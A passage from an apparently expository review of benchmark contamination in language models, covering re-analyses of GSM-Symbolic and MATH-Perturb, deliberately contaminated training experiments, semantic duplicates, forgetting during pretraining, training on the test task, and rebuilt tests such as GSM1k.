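Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. Each template has its own value of u, which is high if its questions are easy. Because a template's 50 variants share one u, they don't count as independent. The researchers wanted to estimate b, the effect of being a variant. To find out how much b could vary by chance, they fitted the equation 2,000 times, each time to a random resample of the templates.

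Only one of the eight significant effects remained significant after a correction for testing 20 models. That effect was in Microsoft's phi-2, whose score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Even so, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants. If rises and falls were equally likely and the models' scores were independent, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 50,000 tries. But the scores aren't independent, because the models all answered the same questions. If the 100 originals are slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model will score lower on the variants, whether or not it has seen the originals.

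There is evidence that the originals were easier, because the variants contain larger numbers. For some cutoffs, the share of numbers below the cutoff is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this and judged the increase too small to matter. When they checked the calculations that Gemma2-9B wrote out, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But over a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

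Długosz and colleagues added number size to their equation, measured as the sum of the numbers' base-10 logarithms. The robe problem scores 0.3 with 2 bolts and 0.9 with 8. With this correction, the variant effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

They also gave the eight models four other prompt formats. One reworded the worked examples, and another divided each solution into "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The last two asked for a short Python program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant effect under any of the new formats. In phi-2, the effect remained with both ordinary-language formats but disappeared with the Python programs, which suggests that phi-2's problem was arithmetic. The researchers found only two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, for which they had no better explanation than learned patterns.

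A drop can persist even when it is no longer statistically significant. When the researchers reworded the examples, Gemma2-9B's drop shrank from 7.9 to 5.5 points, and a drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 original questions. In the format with three headings, the drop almost disappeared, at 0.8 points.

The repeat also failed to reproduce the largest drop in the original study. Gemma-7B had fallen from 50.0% to 25.6%, but in the new test it scored 48.0% and 47.7%. Długosz and colleagues think updated model files may explain such differences. A copying error is also possible, since the original results list the same variant score for Gemma-7B and the version Google trained to follow instructions.

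Mirzadeh and colleagues had already replied to a similar critique, by Desi Ivanova and two co-authors, in an appendix to a later version of their paper. They accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumption that each answer is like a coin toss with a fixed probability. They give the example of a test with ten grade-school questions and ten high-school questions. A student who has mastered only the grade-school material will score 50% every time. They argue that a model should likewise get every renamed version of a question right if it truly understands the question, and every version wrong if it doesn't.

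Gemma2-9B's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. It would be 4.1 if each answer independently had a 79% chance of being correct, so the scores varied less than this simple model of chance predicts. The critics can argue that this variation needs no special explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues can argue that a model that really reasons would hardly vary at all, and they do show that Gemma2-9B sometimes solves a question but fails a copy with different names. That is a reasonable objection to calling the model a reliable reasoner, but it isn't evidence of contamination, because a model that has never seen GSM8K can be inconsistent too.

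### A control built into the benchmark

Another benchmark, MATH, makes it easier to separate exposure from difficulty because its competition problems are split into a training part, which developers are free to use, and a test part. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 of its hardest problems, 164 from the training part and 115 from the test part. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each problem. The simple variant, often just a change of numbers, can be solved by the same method as the original, while the hard variant cannot.

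MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple variants. It solved 5.2% of the original test problems and 7.8% of their variants. If the variants were simply harder, the test score should have dropped too. By the formula for m, the model recalled the answers to about 27% of the training problems.

Llama-3.1-8B had a milder version of the same pattern, falling from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rising slightly on the test problems. In most models, the drop on simple variants came mainly from the training problems. Strong models hardly dropped, and o1-mini rose from 94.3% to 95.0%.

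### Irrelevant additions

The largest effects in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a statement that seems relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and the much weaker Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

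Every model's score fell. Phi-3-mini's fell the most, from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0% on the questions with an irrelevant clause. Drops of this size are far too large to be due to chance. The re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues did not cover this test.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models by adding examples to the prompt. In one test, the examples were eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause. This made no real difference for most models tested, though some weaker models improved a lot. In another, the examples were different problems that had irrelevant clauses, with solutions that ignored them. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

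These failures show a tendency to turn every number into a calculation. A model could pick up this tendency without ever seeing GSM8K, because school problems rarely include information that the solver doesn't need. The failures are not evidence that the models had stored the answers. An irrelevant clause leaves the right answer unchanged, so if the numbers also stayed the same, a model reciting the published answer would pass.

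Some of the added clauses are also ambiguous. In one problem, a customer buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, since giving food away doesn't change what it cost. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. Some people might do the same, but the paper has no human scores for comparison.

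Other errors are harder to excuse. In one problem, o1-preview had to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. It took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

### Changes that defeat the old method

The hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* are meant to show when a model is reusing a memorized method. *MATH-Perturb* changes as little of each problem's text as possible while ensuring that the original solution no longer works and the answer is different. All 18 models did worse on the hard variants. Compared with its score on the simple variants, o1-mini dropped 16.5 points, to 78.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped 12.9, to 78.1%.

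These drops alone are weak evidence of memorization, because the hard variants need more advanced mathematics. The split between training and test problems does not point to exposure either. Compared with its scores on the originals, o1-mini lost more on test problems (17.4 points) than on training problems (14.6), while Gemini lost more on training problems (15.2) than on test problems (13.0).

The models' mistakes are more informative, because some of them match the answer to the unaltered problem. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit between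 the other two, which happens in 20 of the 720 possible orders, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit together, ignored the order and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts, it was right half the time, and about 30% of its errors were of this kind.

This could be recall, but a model that overlooked the order would also get 1/12. A mistake by o1-mini is harder to explain as an oversight. The original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation. The variant changes the equation and asks for only the smallest, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini worked out the solutions correctly but listed both, 10 and 13, following an instruction that was in the original problem but not in its prompt. Even this may not be recall of the original, since "find all solutions" is a very common request.

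Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of the two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to this kind of memorization. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for o1-mini runs from about 19% to 64%. They also looked for models that repeated their solution to the original question word for word and found only one case. Otherwise, the models carried over an assumption or a technique.

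In another experiment, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, so that every model had them available whatever it had seen in training. Nearly all the models improved on the simple variants. On the hard variants, the original helped with some problems but misled the models on others they had solved without it, so most gained less than 5 points overall. Knowing the original can therefore cause errors on an altered version, but the experiment cannot show how often this happens when a model knows the original from training.

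Altered versions of classic puzzles, such as the riddle about the cowboy and his horse, work the same way, because the famous trick that solves the original no longer applies.

### Drops that have shrunk

The scores in *GSM-Symbolic* already show large differences between small models and the strongest ones of 2024. Besides the irrelevant clauses, the researchers added clauses that do affect the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The harder version lowers the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, so the same call costs $18.

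| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The last two are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. New numbers had little effect on them or on GPT-4o, and o1-preview also did well on the longer problems. Competition mathematics shows a similar change. Models, the best of which was GPT-4, had lost between 58% and 80% of their accuracy on an earlier set of MATH variants with new numbers. Huang and colleagues found no such losses on their simple variants and took this as a sign of progress.

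Reasoning models also do better than other models when "none of the others" is the right answer. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1-70B fell from 72% on the original questions to 60%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning matters more than model size. Part of the advantage may come from the test conditions, because the researchers did not ask the other models to reason step by step, and ruling out three options takes several steps.

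The remaining drops were on questions with an irrelevant clause added, where o1-preview still scored about 15 points lower than on ordinary variants, and on problems changed so that the original method no longer works. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025, and later ones can solve far harder mathematics, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would do. A smaller gap also doesn't mean that the newer models had less exposure to the original questions, since a strong model's gap will be close to zero either way.

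The more recent models that Fascendini and colleagues tested on altered riddles did poorly as a group, but they ran without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning seems to have reduced the drops in mathematics, so repeating the riddles with it switched on would show whether it also helps with puzzles whose original answer is famous.

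## Experiments with deliberately contaminated models

Many of the disputes about altered questions are hard to settle because outsiders seldom know whether a model saw the originals. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by contaminating a model themselves, adding some test items to its training data and keeping the rest out. If they choose the items at random, the two groups should be about equally hard, so a large difference in accuracy must come from exposure. A second copy of the model, trained without the added items, shows how the model would have done without them. Since the researchers know which items the contaminated model saw, they can also use it to check whether a probe gives the right answer.

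Fine-tuning an existing model on test items takes little compute, but it concentrates them at the very end of the model's training. Scattering the items through pretraining is closer to accidental contamination, but it takes so much compute that researchers mostly do it with small models.

### Twenty ways of updating a benchmark

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a benchmark's questions removes the advantage of having trained on the originals. To find models that hadn't already been trained on the tests, they checked 14 open models using three detection methods on four benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU, TruthfulQA (which measures how truthful a model's answers are) and GSM8K. Four models failed at least one check, leaving ten with between 3 and 34 billion weights. Passing doesn't prove that a model is clean,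 because detectors can miss exposure. The fifth benchmark, RepliQA, avoids this problem because its questions are about invented entities and it came out only in December 2024.

GPT-4o then updated the questions in 20 ways. Sixteen keep the meaning, including adding typos, using synonyms, translating into Chinese or French, reordering the answer options, and combining up to six changes. The other four produce a new question with a new answer. For example, a question about the Sun's effect on the oceans became one about the Moon and the tides.

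The next step was to contaminate the models by training them on the test items. Mild contamination used three copies of every test item mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. Intensive contamination used only the test items, which each model went through three times. The effect varied widely between models. After intensive contamination, Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points on RepliQA, while Falcon3-10B gained 1.9. The models still predicted ordinary text about as well as before, so the training had not damaged them.

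To judge the updates, Sun and colleagues compared results question by question. Let M be the clean model, M′ the contaminated one, D the original benchmark and D′ the updated one. R(M, D) is the list of M's results on D, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and H is the share of questions on which two lists differ. Then

fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M′, D′))

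Fidelity is high if the update leaves a clean model's results as they were. Resistance is high if training on the original questions doesn't change the results on the updated ones. Here is an invented example with five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original questions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Clean model, updated questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
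| Contaminated model, updated questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first two rows differ only on Q3, so fidelity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The last two differ on Q2, Q4 and Q5, so resistance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A tester who looked only at totals would see 3 out of 5 in both the first and last rows, and might conclude that the update had cancelled the contamination.

The results for MMLU, averaged over the ten models, show the general pattern:

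| Update | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question that asks for analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Small edits kept fidelity high but barely changed resistance, while large edits raised resistance and lowered fidelity. None of the 20 methods significantly raised resistance on all five benchmarks compared with leaving them unchanged, and Sun and colleagues found that none did well on both measures overall.

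The first of these findings is less serious than it sounds. The four methods that write new questions beat the unchanged benchmark on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the only two of the five tests on which the researchers tried them. There was also little room for improvement in some cases. For example, mild contamination left 92% of the results on ARC-Challenge the same even when the benchmark wasn't updated.

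Another weakness of resistance is that it counts every changed result against the update, whatever caused the change. If a model learns some arithmetic from the GSM8K items and then solves more of the updated problems, resistance falls even though the model is generalizing. This may have happened on GSM8K, where even a Chinese translation left resistance at about 0.74 to 0.75, almost the same as with no update. We would expect that result if training had changed how the models handle such problems in any language.

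On RepliQA, by contrast, translation into Chinese scored about 0.96 for both fidelity and resistance, while resistance without an update was 0.71 under mild contamination and 0.60 under intensive contamination. The fidelity score is not very informative here, because clean models get almost every question wrong both before and after translation, so their results match. They can hardly know facts about invented entities, and Yi-1.5-34B can't have had more than about 7% right if it went on to gain 92.9 points. The resistance score is more informative. It suggests that what the models had memorized in English was of little use to them in Chinese.

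### Whether fidelity is a fair requirement

Fidelity penalizes any update that makes a test harder, even when that is the purpose. The hard variants in *MATH-Perturb*, for example, are designed so that the original solution method no longer works. If a clean model solves 90% of the originals and 70% of the variants, its results must differ between the two versions for at least 20% of the problems, so fidelity can't exceed 0.8.

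Sun and colleagues accept that an update with low fidelity may be good, but they treat low fidelity as a warning that the difficulty or subject may have changed and that a person should check the questions. Some of their examples justify the warning. When GPT-4o made six changes at once to the question "At what age can you vote?", it added that the voter lived in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another update turned a question about what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce into one about how their reaction compares with others of its type.

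Fidelity can also be low when an update leaves a question's difficulty and subject unchanged. Reordering the answer options, for example, lowered fidelity on MMLU to 0.81, presumably because the models often picked a different option when the order changed. Some of the lost fidelity therefore comes from unstable models rather than from bad updates.

The requirement is fair for someone who wants to keep using MMLU and compare new scores with old ones, but it is a poor way to judge a test meant to be harder. Experts could check that test's questions and answers instead. Resistance alone would not be enough, because if the questions are too hard for both models, both score zero on every question and resistance is a perfect 1.

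### Semantic duplicates in real training data

The planted items in that experiment were exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues studied semantic duplicates, first measuring how common they are in Olmo 3's training data. They searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program converted each text and each test item into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked out the texts closest to each item. A language model judged whether these were semantic duplicates.

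They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark built from programming competitions, and for every task in MBPP. These figures depend on how reliable the judge was. When checked against human labels, it had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. With as many as 500 candidates per item, that error rate alone could produce a false duplicate for nearly every item, so a stronger model rechecked the pairs the judge had accepted. The judge also missed up to 30% of some kinds of real duplicates, and the search left out most of the pretraining data, so the true share for CodeForces may well be higher.

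All the tested filtering methods together caught only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They used two benchmarks, MBPP (programming tasks) and MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories). As controls, they tested the model on two related benchmarks, HumanEval (also programming tasks) and TrueDetective (detective puzzles). The table gives accuracy in percent.

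| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | TrueDetective | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

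On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, and exact copies helped no more than semantic duplicates. Texts on similar subjects made little difference. The gain looks like shallow generalization, because it reached new MuSR items but not the detective puzzles. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the items the model had seen. Semantic duplicates helped with both halves and also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, so this generalization was not shallow.

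On a third benchmark, ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, but semantic duplicates had almost no effect or made the model worse. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles, so many of the "unseen" ones were not new to it.

The control tests are the weakest part of the study. Random guessing on TrueDetective would score about 24%, and Olmo 3 scored 28% before any fine-tuning. The puzzles may have been too hard for it to show an improvement, even if its reasoning had improved in general. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, whose science questions are a poor match for logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat control scores only weak evidence that the gains didn't transfer.

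The training examples also came with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Olmo 3 may have learned from them how to reason through such stories, and solutions from a better teacher model increased the gains. Most duplicates on the web would not come with such good explanations.

### Contamination at a realistic rate

Half a benchmark is an unusually large amount of contamination, so the researchers estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. Among the 0.1% of training texts closest to an MBPP item, about 40% were semantic duplicates. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.001 gives 4 duplicates of each item per 10,000 texts. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, with four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items, and compared them with copies trained only on clean data.

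After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models outscored the clean ones on unseen items by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three differences were statistically significant. However, Olmo 3 showed no effect after five passes, and part of its later difference came from the clean model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The rate is also somewhat artificial because it comes from MBPP, whose short programming tasks are so common that many people have written the same function. The researchers found no semantic duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. They duplicated all 125 items at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. The experiment shows what would happen if a benchmark like MuSR were as widely duplicated as MBPP, which is plausible for a popular test whose style other people imitate.

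### New items can be inflated too

These results are a problem for any probe that compares old items with new ones of the same kind. After fine-tuning on exact copies, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on the MuSR items it had seen and 87.3% on those it had not. A tester would find a gap of 0.6 points and, using the formula for m, estimate that the model recalled about 5% of the answers. But the fine-tuning had raised both scores by more than 20 points. Keeping half of the items private would not have helped, because scores on the unseen items rose about as much.

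The model can solve new MuSR problems, so its higher score is misleading only when people read it as evidence of reasoning in general. To check whether the improvement extends beyond MuSR, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance.

### Memorizing and learning at the same time

A model that memorizes training items can still learn a method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "we are both knights". Ann must be the knight. If she were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight, but then his statement would be false too. If Ben instead says "we are of different kinds", the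 answer is reversed, and he is the knight.

A program generated the puzzles and altered them, either in wording or in logic. For each set of puzzles, the researchers calculated

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model can still solve after a small change. A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 45 of those 90 once they are altered, has a score of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

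Before fine-tuning, no model tested except OpenAI's o1 solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of one size. GPT-4o-mini reached nearly perfect accuracy on some of its training sets. Memorization scores on the eight-person training puzzles were around 0.5.

Scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on unseen ones. This is better evidence of memorization than a high score alone, which an unreliable model can get without memorizing anything.

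Accuracy on unseen puzzles also rose, and training on puzzles with one number of people generally helped with both larger and smaller ones. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no explanations, it solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. The experiment didn't test whether this generalization extends beyond this family of puzzles to other kinds of logic.

The memorization score and the ability to handle altered puzzles can rise together because the score also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails half of those after they are altered, for a score of 0.20. Later it solves all of them and fails 30% after they are altered. The score rises to 0.30, even though the model now handles alterations better. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama3-8B. As training went on, its memorization score rose, but it failed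 a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were altered.

They also trained models on wrong answers, which can't help a model that only memorizes them. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles. The researchers had made each answer wrong by reversing the roles of a random number of people in the puzzle, so the answers were still partly right, and the model may have learned from the correct parts. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when at most half were.

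Familiar patterns still caused errors. When the researchers redefined knights as liars and knaves as truthful, the models' accuracy fell almost to zero. The models may have ignored the new definition because knights are usually honest, both in these puzzles and in stories. A probe that found recall in these models would have been correct, but concluding from this that they couldn't solve the puzzles would have been a mistake.

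### How models forget test items

Fine-tuning experiments test a model straight after it has seen the items. In pretraining, a model may read a test question and then trillions of other tokens. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch and scattered questions from seven benchmarks through the data, repeating some of them up to 144 times. They kept 10,000 other questions out. The first set of models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, an amount known as Chinchilla-optimal after an earlier language model. Their accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

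| Model size | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 774 million weights | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion weights | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four exposures were enough to add about 15 points in the two larger models. But many developers now train models for much longer than this. In a 124-million-weight model, 12 exposures added 18 points after training on twice the standard amount of text, but had no detectable effect after training on 15 times the standard amount.

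To see whether forgetting was the cause, the researchers put all the test items into one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After a further five times the standard amount of text, the model had no advantage left, even on questions it had seen 144 times. Part of the advantage remained, however, when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text.

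A larger model behaved similarly. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B and trained it on four benchmarks, repeating each question four times. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then ran 13% of the remaining normal training, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

One mechanism behind this is weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, the share of an early update that remains after T steps is

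(1 − γλ)ᵀ

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that their small model forgot faster than this formula predicts. Using the actual, changing learning rates of larger models, they estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%, but they couldn't test this directly. An early example can also affect a model indirectly, by changing what it learns from later ones.

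Forgetting doesn't always go this far. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on seven times the standard amount of text. Four exposures added about 1 point, but 144 still added 19. The repetitions continued throughout this run, so the model had less time to forget the last of them. Bordt and colleagues had also found that questions had a stronger effect when spread evenly over training than when concentrated near the beginning or the end.

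These results are reassuring about accidental contamination with a few copies of a test early in pretraining. They are less reassuring about test items in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning data, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data, because little or no further training follows. Semantic duplicates of common tasks may also be harder to forget, since they keep appearing in the training data. The forgetting experiments used only exact copies, so they don't show how long the effect of reworded items lasts.

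### Practice for the kind of test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on problems of the same type as the test items, without using the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, and they think it is probably unavoidable. One example is adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. A subtler example is choosing the pretraining mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

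They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices. Since a model usually does better if its developer spends more computing power on it, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the point at which models start to exceed r, and α is how fast accuracy rises beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

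The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, whose advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.

An experiment in which the researchers deliberately gave some models an advantage supports their explanation. Using only older models, they fine-tuned one copy of each on the practice material and left another copy alone. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the advantage of newer models. The researchers then applied their correction by giving both groups further practice, and the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

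They also tested whether the newer models might have memorized MMLU. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which possible answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Scored this way, newer models had almost no advantage. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Their lead on MMLU nearly disappeared when the options were removed. If they had memorized answers to MMLU, some of that lead should have remained after the change of format. More likely, they were better at answering multiple-choice questions.

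Even after so much practice, the models did not all get the same score. Those with more pretraining computing power still did better, and the relationship between computing power and score was even closer than before. But newer models no longer did better than older ones with the same computing power.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to how organizers handled altitude at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, so the organizers let everyone do the same. Hardt takes a similar view of benchmarks in general, which he regards as broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) argues that evaluators cannot know or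 control what a model saw in training, and that this threatens the validity of rankings.

Later work applies the remedy more widely. Benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they are meant to measure similar skills. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that rankings agree much better if every model gets the same preparation for each benchmark, and they recommend making this standard practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead prepares models with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data for the task. This also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, closer together. Such agreement is encouraging, but the benchmarks could still share a bias.

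Equal preparation measures how well a model could do after practice, which is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune it. It is less useful to someone who wants to use the model as it is, because the skill its developer has already trained into it is then a real advantage. Contaminated models could also keep part of their advantage, since practice on other questions doesn't give clean models the test answers that contaminated ones have memorized. Finally, the method requires training every model in the comparison, which outsiders can't do with models that companies offer only in finished form.

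## Questions that did not exist during training

Outsiders can't retrain a company's model, but they can give it questions written after its training ended. The model can't have memorized the answers from a copy of those questions in its training data. Some researchers rebuild an old test with new questions meant to be equally hard and compare the model's scores on the two versions. Others collect questions with known publication dates and compare its scores on those published before and after its training cutoff. A higher score on the older questions suggests recall only if the newer ones are equally hard.

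### Rebuilding a mathematics test

GSM1k is a rebuilt version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. In one new problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so he should sell them at $44 each.

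The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped every problem on which the two answers differed. After this check and a quality audit, 1,375 remained. The answers to these tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to correct this, leaving 1,205. This avoids a weakness of the GSM-Symbolic variants, which had larger numbers than the originals.

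Several checks suggested that the two sets matched. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier. Two old models that could not have trained on GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

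The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points. With more than 1,200 problems in each set, the standard error of a gap is at most 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. By the formula for m, a model that scores 56% on the old problems and 50% on the new ones recalls about 12% of the old answers.

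The strongest models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

To see whether the gaps came from exposure, the researchers measured how readily each model would reproduce the GSM8K test set. For a problem of c characters made up of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they calculated

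familiarity = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The result is closer to zero when the model finds the text more predictable. Models with higher familiarity tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). That is a modest link, since a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the link stronger, but the main text describes it as the correlation itself.

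Some models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest familiarity and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K problems, had high familiarity but almost no gap. Zhang, Da and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably not the whole explanation. A developer could also produce a gap by training on similar problems, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K.

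GSM1k was private at first, but Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face now offers a copy of the data, so the benchmark will be of little use for testing future models. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k, has been out of use since January 2025.

### Rebuilding a test of truthfulness

A holdout is part of a dataset that developers set aside and never use to build a model. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) propose making one retroactively and call it a retro-holdout. They made one for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers that many people believe. One question asks when brain plasticity stops, and the correct answer is that it lasts through adulthood.

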